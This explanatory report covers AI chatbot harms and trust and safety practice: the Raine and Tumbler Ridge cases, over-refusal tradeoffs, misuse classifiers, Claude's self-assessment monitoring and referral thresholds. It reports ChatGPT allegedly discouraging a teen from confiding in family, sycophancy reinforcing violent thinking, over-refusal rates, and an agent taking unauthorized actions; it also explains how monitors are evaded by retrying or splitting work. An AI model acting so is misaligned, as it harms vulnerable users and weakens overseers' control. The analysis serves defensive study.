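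In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that as a conversation grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block content because they rated it as less serious than it was.

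Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August, the day the company published this. Their son Adam had died by suicide in April at 16. They bring seven claims in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), including defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. They say it encouraged him to think positively at first, but began giving him information about methods of suicide in January 2025. They allege that it repeatedly advised him to seek help but also discouraged him several times from confiding in his family.

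They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system, which scores messages for self-harm content, repeatedly flagged Adam's messages and that the company did nothing. If that is true, the trained model was only part of the failure, because another safeguard detected the danger and nobody acted on it. The Raines also allege that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

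OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to crisis resources and people he trusted. It also said he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, had found information about suicide elsewhere, and had broken the terms of service.

The two accounts conflict about who was responsible, but parts of both could be true. A model could recommend a hotline a hundred times and still give dangerous answers in between, which would fit the pattern OpenAI described in its August post. But the post doesn't name Adam, and the company has admitted a general weakness in long conversations without admitting that it contributed to his death.

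The case was still pending in December 2026. In San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued on 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, although the Raines had opposed this. The order also paused all twelve cases until a judge was assigned to handle them together. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift thought the litigation could last for years.

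OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits by 1 December, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service, which would protect the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The newest plaintiff's son was 15 and died in April 2026, eight months after OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards. His father alleges that ChatGPT romanticized death and didn't end the conversation when the boy expressed suicidal thoughts.

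Eight state attorneys general have taken up some of the same complaints. They sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, chiefly for claiming that its products were safer than they were. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the states also treat sycophancy as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. In its account of April 2025, OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of a reward, so the states and the company disagree about intent as well as harm.

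### What the model can't see about the user

A model that behaved perfectly in long conversations would still have to answer short ones, such as the painkiller question in a new chat. The reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x as r(x, y), which doesn't include who typed the prompt. The same answer therefore gets the same score whether it goes to a nurse, a parent or a person at risk of suicide. Training can at most find the answer that works best on average.

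That average depends heavily on who tends to ask. Suppose giving the exact figure for a dangerous dose scores 10 when a nurse or parent asks and −200 when a person at risk asks. General safety advice with an emergency number scores 6 for the nurse or parent and 5 for the person at risk. If 1% of the people asking are at risk, the exact figure averages 7.9 and the general advice about 6.0, so the exact figure looks better. If 5% are at risk, the exact figure averages −0.5, while the general advice still averages about 6.0.

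The right answer to the same question can depend on who is asking. More ratings of that question can help the model serve the average user, but they can't help it identify which user it is answering. Casper and colleagues classed missing information as a tractable problem because developers can show raters more context, but that works only when the context exists. A rater who knows that the user is a nurse can teach the model to answer nurses well, but the trained model still has to find out whether a user is a nurse.

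Earlier messages in the conversation sometimes help. If the user has just written about feeling hopeless, the painkiller question means something different, and a model can learn to respond to that. But the warning may have come in another chat a week earlier. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT can use them in later chats when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time and says they are not for general personalization.

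A note from last week could lead ChatGPT to check on the user before discussing doses. There would be no such note if the person had given no earlier warning, had opened a new account or had been confiding in a different company's chatbot. A person at risk can also claim to be a nurse, and a model can't reliably check that from text alone.

### Refusing too much

A company that can't tell its users apart could make the model more cautious with all of them, but the model would then refuse some requests that the policy permits, a problem known as over-refusal. In OpenAI's 2024 comparison, the model trained on human safety labels refused needlessly more often than the one trained with rule-based rewards (15% versus 3%), but it gave fewer harmful answers to real unsafe prompts (0.2% versus 4%).

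Suppose a chatbot gets 1,000 sensitive requests, of which 10 are unsafe and 990 are permitted. At those rates, the model trained on human labels would refuse about 120 more permitted requests and give about 0.4 fewer harmful answers, or around 300 needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. This figure is only a rough guide because the rates come from different sets of prompts. Whether the tradeoff is acceptable depends heavily on the subject of the requests. Refusing 300 novelists may be justified if it withholds one set of instructions for a weapon, but refusing 300 parents who are trying to find out whether a child needs an ambulance would do much more harm, some of it physical.

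GPT-6 Astra refused less than its predecessor without becoming less safe, so the trade-off between reducing refusals and staying safe isn't fixed. A model that interprets requests more accurately can improve on both measures because it makes fewer mistakes about which requests are dangerous.

Refusal rates have also become harder to interpret. When models mostly either complied or refused, counting refusals gave a reasonable idea of how often they failed to help people. OpenAI now trains its models to give partial answers. If a nurse asks for a dose and gets only general advice about medicine safety, that doesn't count as a refusal, but she still has to look the dose up elsewhere. To count her case, a test would have to measure whether the answer met the user's legitimate need, which again requires knowing who the user was.

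The measured refusal rate also depends on the choice of prompts. A test of innocent questions that sound dangerous will produce a higher rate than a random sample of ChatGPT's traffic, where many people want help with emails or homework. The rate can be low across all traffic but high among nurses, crime writers or people who need to talk about self-harm.

### How far newer training has narrowed the gaps

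OpenAI has responded to much of this criticism by saying that its newer models do better. When it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the model gave non-ideal responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o. That October, after working with clinicians, it reported that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o and that an updated version was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

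The May 2026 update dealt directly with danger that emerges slowly. OpenAI measured how often its models gave the intended safe response in simulated high-risk conversations:

| Type of test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% improvement | 16% improvement |
| Several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% improvement | 52% improvement |

These are real gains on the weakness OpenAI had admitted nine months earlier. They also make the problem of long conversations look less fundamental than Casper and colleagues thought, at least if developers build training and tests specifically for it.

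OpenAI published the improvements without the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how much danger remains. A 50% improvement could take a model from 20% safe responses to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. Most people would consider the first model unfit for someone in crisis. The October figure of 95% is easier to interpret, but it would still mean up to one failure in 20 of the difficult cases tested.

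OpenAI also checked the safety summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken summary could make ChatGPT treat a nurse as a person at risk in later chats. In ordinary conversations, users had no meaningful preference between answers written with and without the summaries. That suggests the summaries do little damage to everyday use, but doesn't show how often they make the model too cautious on sensitive subjects.

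The tests for GPT-6 Astra used conversations that earlier models handled badly. This helps show whether a new model has improved, but it doesn't reliably estimate how often the model fails in normal use. In both sets of tests, OpenAI decided what counted as a good response, so a model can pass by following a policy that is wrong for some users. The tests also don't record what happened to people after a conversation, so a reply that correctly recommends a hotline counts as a success whether or not the person would have called it.

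## How trust and safety teams police a generative AI service

Some harmful answers will get past a released model's training, and some users will keep trying until they get one. Trust and safety teams look for these answers and users while the service is running. Anthropic said in August 2025 that its Safeguards team writes the rules for using Claude, looks for violations, acts against accounts and investigates serious misuse. Most other AI companies probably work in a similar order.

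### Writing the rules

Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out what people may and may not do with Claude. It covers subjects such as child safety, elections and hacking, with more detailed guidance for industries such as healthcare and finance. When Anthropic drafts a rule, it considers five kinds of harm (physical, psychological, economic, societal and harm to people's autonomy), how likely the misuse is and how widely it could spread. Anthropic treats this as a way of thinking about harm rather than a formal grading system, so two staff members could still disagree about a hard case.

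The team also tests its rules with outside experts in subjects such as terrorism and mental health. The experts help identify areas of concern, and the team then checks Claude's answers to difficult prompts against the policy. Before the 2024 US election, the team worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organization, to examine when Claude might give people outdated voting information. The users affected had broken no rule that would call for a warning or ban, so Anthropic changed the product by adding a banner that sent users to a voting information site.

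Tests before a launch can also show where the company will need enforcement. When Anthropic tested a feature that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the feature could help people produce more spam. Before release, the team built new ways to detect this misuse and made it possible to switch the feature off for suspicious accounts.

### Detection without a social network

*Speed-Running Content Moderation*, a 2026 essay from the evaluation company Forum AI by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, describes how social media companies got better at finding violations partly by paying less attention to the content of posts. Early classifiers looked for forbidden words and images, and people evaded them by misspelling slurs, putting text inside pictures and inventing new code words every week. Companies then turned to behaviour, which was a far more reliable signal. A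 misinformation classifier might barely use a post's text and instead measure the speed and pattern of resharing, because coordinated accounts reshare posts in recognizable ways.

Instead of deleting a post, a social network can also rank it lower, stop recommending it to strangers or refuse to let anyone pay to promote it. Companies usually set stricter standards for posts they recommend and posts that could reach a large audience.

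Unlike on a social network, one model writes a chatbot's answer and suggests what to ask next, usually to one person, so there is no resharing to measure and no post to take down. If a user asks for a fake news article and then posts it on a social network, the resharing happens on a service that the AI company doesn't run. AI companies can still look for unusual activity on an account, or for many accounts acting together, but they depend much more on the text of the conversation. Relying on text would have been a severe handicap ten years ago, but it is less of one now because language models are much better at reading than the old classifiers were.

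Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude that it has prompted or fine-tuned to detect particular violations. Several can run at once during a conversation, each checking for a different harm. Together they process trillions of tokens, so the team has to keep them efficient as well as accurate. When one detects a likely attempt to write spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer.

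Images of child sexual abuse, which the industry calls CSAM (child sexual abuse material), need a different method because possessing them is a crime in most countries. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) explains that a fairly small number of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, used to circulate repeatedly. Companies could therefore find most of them with perceptual hashes, digital fingerprints that barely change when someone resizes or slightly edits a picture. Anthropic checks images uploaded to its products against databases of these fingerprints. Platforms do the same for violent extremism, using a shared database that by early 2024 covered about 408,000 images, videos and texts.

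A hash match is strong evidence because someone has already identified the original image. But new images have no hash on file, and image generators can now produce them in large numbers. OpenAI has therefore used hash matching for known material and a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety organization, for uncatalogued material.

### Claude's assessment of its own conversations

Having a second language model check every conversation is expensive because it has to read everything again. In October 2026, Zhang, Xia and colleagues, in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, introduced a cheaper method that Anthropic had been using since June. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction asking it to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then writes a brief assessment, which covers:

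- whether the request may be harmful, and in what way
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence explanation

The method needs little extra computation because a language model stores intermediate calculations for text it has already processed in a KV cache. When Claude finishes an answer, the calculations for the whole conversation are still available, and the assessment adds only a few tokens. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarizing Anthropic's results in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026), put the extra computation at under 2%, compared with nearly a quarter for some separate classifiers. Users don't see the assessments, which don't become part of the conversation.

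Anthropic taught Claude to write safety assessments in two stages, according to Phoenix. First, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, read the full safety rules and wrote example assessments for Claude to imitate. This stage trained Claude to predict only the assessment, not the harmful request or the answer before it, so that Claude wouldn't learn bad behaviour from the examples. In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewarded assessments that had the right format, verdict, category and subcategory, correctly recorded whether Claude had refused, and gave a priority close to the stronger model's.

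Zhang and colleagues compared Claude Fable 5's assessments with the flags of a stronger classifier. At a 1% false-positive rate, Claude caught 78% of the conversations the classifier had flagged and 94% of the high-priority ones. Phoenix reports that among four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% and the largest 96% at the same false-positive rate. The researchers also removed all training examples of cyberattacks or financial fraud and found that Claude still caught almost as many of those cases. This is encouraging because people will keep inventing kinds of misuse that are not in any training set.

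These tests compare Claude's self-assessments with the labels of a stronger classifier, so 78% isn't the share of truly harmful conversations that Claude catches. Suppose the stronger classifier finds 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations. Self-assessment would find 78% of those, or 702. The test couldn't show whether it also found any of the other 100, because those would be counted as false positives. Claude also learned the task from a stronger Claude model, so it is likely to miss what that model misses. Separately, a model fooled by a request may also misjudge its own answer.

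Using self-assessment to block attacks as they happened reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%, according to Phoenix. A blocked attacker learns that one wording failed and can try another. Anthropic therefore records the flags silently, so attackers get no such feedback, but the user still gets the answer. Silent flags work best against people who have to keep coming back, such as scammers, and do little about someone who needs only one dangerous answer.

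### Why most flags are false

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds low, but harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a service has a million conversations, of which 1,000 are harmful, and suppose the 78% and 1% figures hold against the truth and not just against another classifier. Then:

true flags = 0.78 × 1,000 = 780

false flags = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

precision = 780 / (780 + 9,990) ≈ 7%

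About 13 of every 14 flagged conversations would be harmless, and the system would still miss 220 harmful ones. The precision depends heavily on how common the harm is, even when the classifier stays exactly the same:

| Harmful conversations per million | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 100 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |

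The most serious harms are usually the rarest, which is one reason to be careful with results from small or artificial tests. Anthropic reported that a classifier for questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of them in a preliminary test on synthetic data, with no false positives. But if a test contained 300 harmless examples, a classifier with a true false-positive rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of producing no false positives. In real traffic, false positives at that rate would far outnumber the few real cases.

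A company could require a higher score before flagging a conversation. This would remove many false flags but miss more harmful conversations. For severe harms, it usually makes more sense to keep the threshold low and sort the flags afterwards.

One way to sort the flagged conversations is to run a second, more accurate classifier on them alone. Anthropic does this in its newer constitutional classifiers, a set of filters around the model. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. The first can be oversensitive because a false flag leads to a closer look rather than a refusal. Suppose a second check in the example above kept 95% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones. That would leave 741 true flags and about 500 false ones, raising precision from 7% to about 60%.

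Good priority scores also let reviewers read the worst cases first. If reviewers have time for only 500 of the 10,770 flagged conversations, a random 500 would contain about 36 harmful ones, most of which might be minor. The 94% figure for high-priority conversations therefore matters more to reviewers than the overall 78% figure.

Flags also become more informative when a company adds them up. According to Phoenix, Anthropic groups flags by organization each night and sends accounts with several high-priority flags in one day to the safety team. If a harmless customer has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1 in 1,000. A customer with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three.

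Real mistakes aren't independent, though. A hospital's poisons unit might ask about overdoses all day and set off the same false flag every time. Large customers will also collect false flags through volume alone, since 10,000 harmless conversations would produce about 100. So the team has to compare the number of flags with the customer's traffic, and somebody has to look at what the customer is doing.

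### What human reviewers do

Reading all 10,770 flagged conversations at three minutes each would take about 540 hours. Companies therefore let software handle most cases and have people review the ones that need judgement. In Anthropic's older description of its process, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, violations that pass certain thresholds trigger automated actions and reviews, while staff decide the edge cases and regularly audit the classifiers.

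A reviewer can face the same uncertainty as the model about the painkiller question. If a classifier flags a user who asks about lethal doses five times in an evening, the rest of the conversation may show whether the user is writing a novel or is in serious danger, but if it doesn't, the reviewer will have to guess.

Anthropic can also prevent some false flags before they reach anyone. Security researchers, for example, attack computer systems with the owner's permission, and their conversations look a lot like a criminal's. Phoenix describes how an administrator can note in the self-assessment instruction which system the researchers may test. Claude then doesn't flag work on that system but still flags attacks on anything else.

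### A classifier for new images of abuse

In child safety work, each false flag takes reviewers away from real cases, which are themselves traumatic to look at. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced an image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 to reduce this burden. The classifier scores how likely an unfamiliar image is to be child sexual abuse material, and human reviewers use the score to decide what to examine. A separate signal indicates whether the image may be AI-generated. OpenAI built the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects reports of such material in the United States, and trained and tested it on restricted data from past cases. Organizations that OpenAI has vetted can use it for free.

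In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) also reports that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because if 100 flags fall to 52 and the number of correct ones stays the same, each remaining flag is 100/52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. Reviewers would therefore check about half as many images to find the same number of abusive ones. These figures don't show what share of flagged images are abusive, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 80%.

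Three companies tested the classifier before release, and each measured something different. At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM, so this figure measures precision only for the images the classifier was surest about. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, which depends on the company's rules as well as on the classifier. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualize children. This figure measures recall, so it doesn't show how many of the flags were false. The three results can't be averaged or ranked, but those from fal and invideo AI suggest that the classifier's precision in use is much higher than the 7% in the example above.

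OpenAI also published a model card, a document describing how it built and tested the classifier. No company had done this for a CSAM classifier before, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST makes free trust and safety software and worked with OpenAI on the release, so it isn't neutral, but it also reports that the classifier does worse on images of the youngest children, that OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, and that its precision can differ a lot between real traffic and a test set.

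Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups in the test. If the test images are representative, the signal is between two and a half and four times as likely to miss an abusive image of a Black child as one of a child from another group. Rodriguez and colleagues still praise OpenAI for publishing the figure. They think other companies' classifiers probably have similar gaps, but outsiders can't check because those companies don't publish their results.

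### Warnings, suspensions and appeals

When a reviewer or an automated system finds a violation, the company has to decide how severely to respond. Anthropic warns users and, in severe cases, closes their accounts. It also tries to block fraudulent sign-ups, since banned users could otherwise quickly open new accounts.

OpenAI's November announcement included more detailed steps for responding to people who try to use ChatGPT to find sexual material involving children. ChatGPT already blocked these requests. It now also interrupts the attempt with a warning that explains the possible consequences and points the person to specialist help. OpenAI removes the conversation and suspends access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though the help stays available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities.

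The offer of help reflects a view that some people can still be talked out of offending. OpenAI designed the approach with child-protection organizations, including the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Joel Scanlan, a University of Tasmania researcher, independently evaluated a trial of the messages, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026).

Starting with a small penalty also limits the damage from false flags. If a company automatically closed every flagged account in the earlier example, it would be wrong 13 times out of 14. Losing a day's access harms a wrongly flagged user much less than losing years of saved work. A warning can also help the company distinguish people who misunderstood the rules, who will often stop, from determined offenders, who often won't.

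Some flags shouldn't lead to a penalty. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude.ai that scans for signs of suicide or self-harm, including in fiction, and directs users to support. If it flags a novelist by mistake, she sees a crisis number she doesn't need. Because that does so little harm, Anthropic can make this classifier far more sensitive than one that leads to bans.

Appeals let users challenge the mistakes that remain. ROOST's free moderation tool, Coop, includes an appeals process and records each decision, which makes it easier for a second reviewer to see why the first one acted. OpenAI accepts appeals, but Anthropic didn't mention them in its 2025 account of Safeguards. Users can't appeal a silent flag because they don't know about it. Appeals also give a one-sided picture of a classifier's errors, because users contest wrongful suspensions but don't report their own violations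 when the classifier misses them.

### Reports to and from outsiders

Some violations are crimes, and closing the account doesn't protect the victim. Companies in the United States report child sexual abuse material (CSAM) to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which received more than 20 million reports in 2024. According to Kelley and colleagues, a single viral meme in 2023 caused NCMEC to receive over a million reports in one day for the first time. Staff could cope only because software grouped the copies together. A million different AI-generated images couldn't be grouped that way. The 43 trust and safety experts in the researchers' workshops expected attackers to outpace existing defences at first.

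AI companies now send reports too. During one investigation, self-assessment found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse by a single customer of Anthropic's API, the service businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic passed the evidence to NCMEC, according to Phoenix. One customer could therefore visibly affect a year's statistics, and ROOST warns that the number of reports reflects how hard companies look as well as how much abuse there is. A few companies send the overwhelming majority of reports, while thousands of registered providers report too little or nothing.

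Smaller companies often lack the staff and software to do better. OpenAI requires organizations to have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC before they can use its image classifier. Coop provides both for free. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a programme in which companies share signals about child exploitation, so that evidence from one service can help another find the same offender. This gives AI companies a little of the information they miss because they can't see what happens on social networks.

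Outsiders also send reports to the companies. Anthropic has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities and pays people who find weaknesses in its classifiers. These reports are valuable because they come from people who try to break the system and are willing to explain how they did it.

### Investigating organized misuse

Classifiers and user reports work well when a single conversation is clearly harmful. Organized groups can evade them by spreading the work across many conversations. Suppose someone asks Claude for 400 short comments about a local election, each in a different chat and in the voice of a different resident. Every comment might be polite and permitted, so only someone who sees all 400 would suspect a campaign to fake public opinion.

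To find such cases, Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization. Claude summarizes each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries together for signs of a problem with the account. In the election example, the pattern would be obvious from 400 summaries that all mention a comment by an invented local resident. Anthropic uses this technique mainly to monitor computer use and possible hacking. A separate tool groups conversations from across the service into broad topics, which shows the team how people use Claude without focusing on any one person.

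Investigators then add evidence from outside the conversations, which is unavailable to a classifier that reads only the current chat. They compare an account's activity with normal use, looking for things like sudden spikes, and check suspicious details against public code and security companies' reports. They also watch social media, messaging services and hacker forums where people may discuss misusing Claude.

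In late 2025, Anthropic disrupted an espionage campaign in which suspected state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about thirty organizations. The model did most of the work by itself. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, criminal groups and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) were by then running similar AI-driven campaigns.

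That same month, Anthropic stopped a group that was using Claude Code for "pig-butchering" scams, in which criminals win a victim's trust over weeks and then persuade them to hand over their savings. Phoenix reports that the group was writing scripts to automate the scam on a large scale, and that self-assessment flags led investigators to it. Plenty of honest businesses also ask for scripts that send messages automatically, but the pattern of flags gave Anthropic a reason to look at what these scripts were for. Closing one account after one suspicious request would have removed much less of the operation, and the group would have learned what to avoid next time.

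Investigations also improve the automated systems. Self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed, and the team has used those findings to improve its other classifiers. In a few applications where Claude works as an agent, carrying out tasks with little supervision, the assessments also recorded Claude taking actions that the user hadn't authorized, a problem that banning the user wouldn't fix.

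## Where detection and enforcement fall short

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT account for content about violence. Reviewers read the conversations and OpenAI closed the account, but it didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Because OpenAI had detected the violation and enforced its rules, the disputes since then are largely about what else it should have done.

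### The Tumbler Ridge case

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave a detailed account in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence on 26 February 2026. The reviewers found that the user had broken the usage policy, but they didn't see the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for referring an account to the police. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* reports that the company had considered alerting the Canadian authorities.

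The user also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who come back after a ban, but it missed this account. The company found it only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police.

The 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and a younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at a school, and then herself. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that about two dozen other people were injured.

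OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" in a letter that the local news site Tumbler RidgeLines (2026) published on 24 April. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to DW.

On 29 April, families of the victims filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco. Their law firm, Edelson PC (2026), lists claims including negligence, wrongful death, aiding and abetting, and product liability. On 2 September, people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed thirty more suits. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that Eby blamed the company for these new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation.

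British Columbia itself sued OpenAI on 21 September. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026), the province wants OpenAI to pay its recovery costs, including the cost of replacing the school, and wants a court to order changes in how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence.

OpenAI and the plaintiffs agree on the outline of events but disagree about much of what happened inside the company:

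| Subject | OpenAI's account | The plaintiffs' allegations |
|---|---|---|
| The review in June 2025 | Reviewers found a violation but no credible and imminent planning | The safety team found a credible threat to real people and urged OpenAI to tell the police |
| The decision not to refer | Public relations played no part, and the chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wasn't involved | Lehane or someone under him overruled the safety team, and Altman approved the decision |
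| The second account | OpenAI didn't know about it until after the attack | The user continued the same conversations and OpenAI again did nothing |
| ChatGPT's answers | OpenAI has zero tolerance for using its tools to assist violence, and has since improved ChatGPT's responses to distress | OpenAI designed the model in a way that reinforced violent thinking |

The allegation about Lehane is the most damaging, but so far the public evidence for it is thin. One of the September complaints makes it "on information and belief", a legal phrase for a claim the plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" and told Bond that the investigators and the legal department report to him. British Columbia's complaint draws on whistleblowers and on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. The plaintiffs are asking for internal messages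 from June 2025, which would probably settle the matter.

### Two faults and two kinds of safety work

The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of failing to report a danger it had seen and of building a model that made the danger worse. A South Korean lawyer distinguishes the two claims in a column, 정 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*. The second claim concerns GPT-4o, whose sycophantic update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The plaintiffs say OpenAI designed the model to accept and reinforce a user's violent thoughts when it should have restrained them.

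Each of these claims concerns a different kind of safety work. Trust and safety teams decide whether to call the police, while alignment training largely determines whether a model goes along with violent thinking. Calling the police in June would not have changed how GPT-4o answered other users, and even if GPT-4o had argued against violence in every reply, OpenAI would still have known about a possibly dangerous person and told nobody.

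The claims also require different evidence. To win on the failure to report, the plaintiffs will probably have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who weren't its customers, and that a report could have prevented the attack. The claim about the model depends much more on what ChatGPT wrote and whether it influenced the shooter. A similar question arises in Florida, where the attorney general is criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The accused gunman allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice.

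정 warns against treating OpenAI's admissions as proof of liability. OpenAI admits that it closed the account and didn't call the police, but nobody has yet established in court how specific the conversations were, who made the decision or whether the police could have stopped the attack. He also doesn't accept the company's threshold as a defence. OpenAI wrote that threshold itself, so the law could still have required it to report a case that fell short of it. The court will have to decide whether the threshold was careful enough.

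### From a flag to a decision

Better classifiers wouldn't have changed the June decision, because the classifier had already found the account. The same pattern appears in other lawsuits. Adam Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted. In a stalking case that Edelson PC filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged her former partner's account for "mass casualty weapons" and that a human reviewer then restored it.

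She also says she reported him to OpenAI. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but didn't restrict the account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. Police eventually arrested him, and he faced four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. If her account is accurate, OpenAI had warnings from both its software and a victim, and neither led to lasting action.

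Reviewers can make this kind of mistake because they judge a person from a transcript. They also have limited time. OpenAI reserves its in-depth investigations, in which staff assess the level of risk using structured criteria, for a small subset of cases. Suppose a service has 500 million weekly users and one in 100,000 writes something each week that deserves such an investigation, making 5,000 cases a week. If each takes three hours, 40 investigators working 35 hours a week could finish about 467, or fewer than one in ten. The company would have to hire many more investigators, spend less time on each case or raise the threshold for investigating.

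Banning an account also doesn't necessarily stop the person behind it, about whom the company often knows little. If they come back unrecognized, reviewers won't have the history that made the earlier conversations alarming. They could also move to another company's chatbot, where nobody has seen the earlier warning. This may not matter much with a spammer, because the ban still wastes their time and money. But when someone is planning to kill people, a ban without a referral can mean that the only organization aware of the danger stops monitoring it.

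OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who return, concentrating on the highest-risk offenders. It has also changed its criteria for calling the police. It no longer requires a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before it considers the risk imminent and credible. O'Leary wrote that under these criteria the company would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered the account today.

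OpenAI had started revising the criteria several months before her letter, so the new version may have been in use before the attack. If it was, reviewing accounts closed under the old criteria might have led to a referral in time. Companies often retrain classifiers on old cases, and they could also review old decisions whenever they change a threshold, at least for the most serious kinds of violence.

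### The case for a high referral threshold

In June 2025, eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack, an investigator couldn't know which of the people writing about gun violence would attack someone. The attack draws attention to one account and not to similar accounts with harmless owners, so it is easy to conclude that OpenAI should report far more people. But false flags far outnumber true ones when the harm is rare, so a low threshold would send the police to many people who were writing fiction, venting or describing thoughts that frightened them.

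The trade-off can be written as a simple rule. Let p be the probability that a user will carry out an attack, and q the probability that a report would prevent it. B is the harm that the attack would do, and C is the harm of reporting someone who wasn't going to attack anyone. A referral does more good than harm if

p × q × B > (1 − p) × C

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken report, and a report has a 10% chance of preventing it. Then the company should refer any user with more than about a 1% chance of carrying out an attack. This policy would be worth it even though roughly 99 of every 100 borderline referrals would concern people who weren't going to attack anyone.

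The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If a report has a 50% chance of preventing the attack, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. If the chance stays at 10% but an attack is only 100 times as bad as a mistaken report, the threshold rises to about 9%. Two sensible people could therefore choose thresholds that differ by a factor of 45. They would also struggle to estimate p, since a company rarely learns what a user did after logging off.

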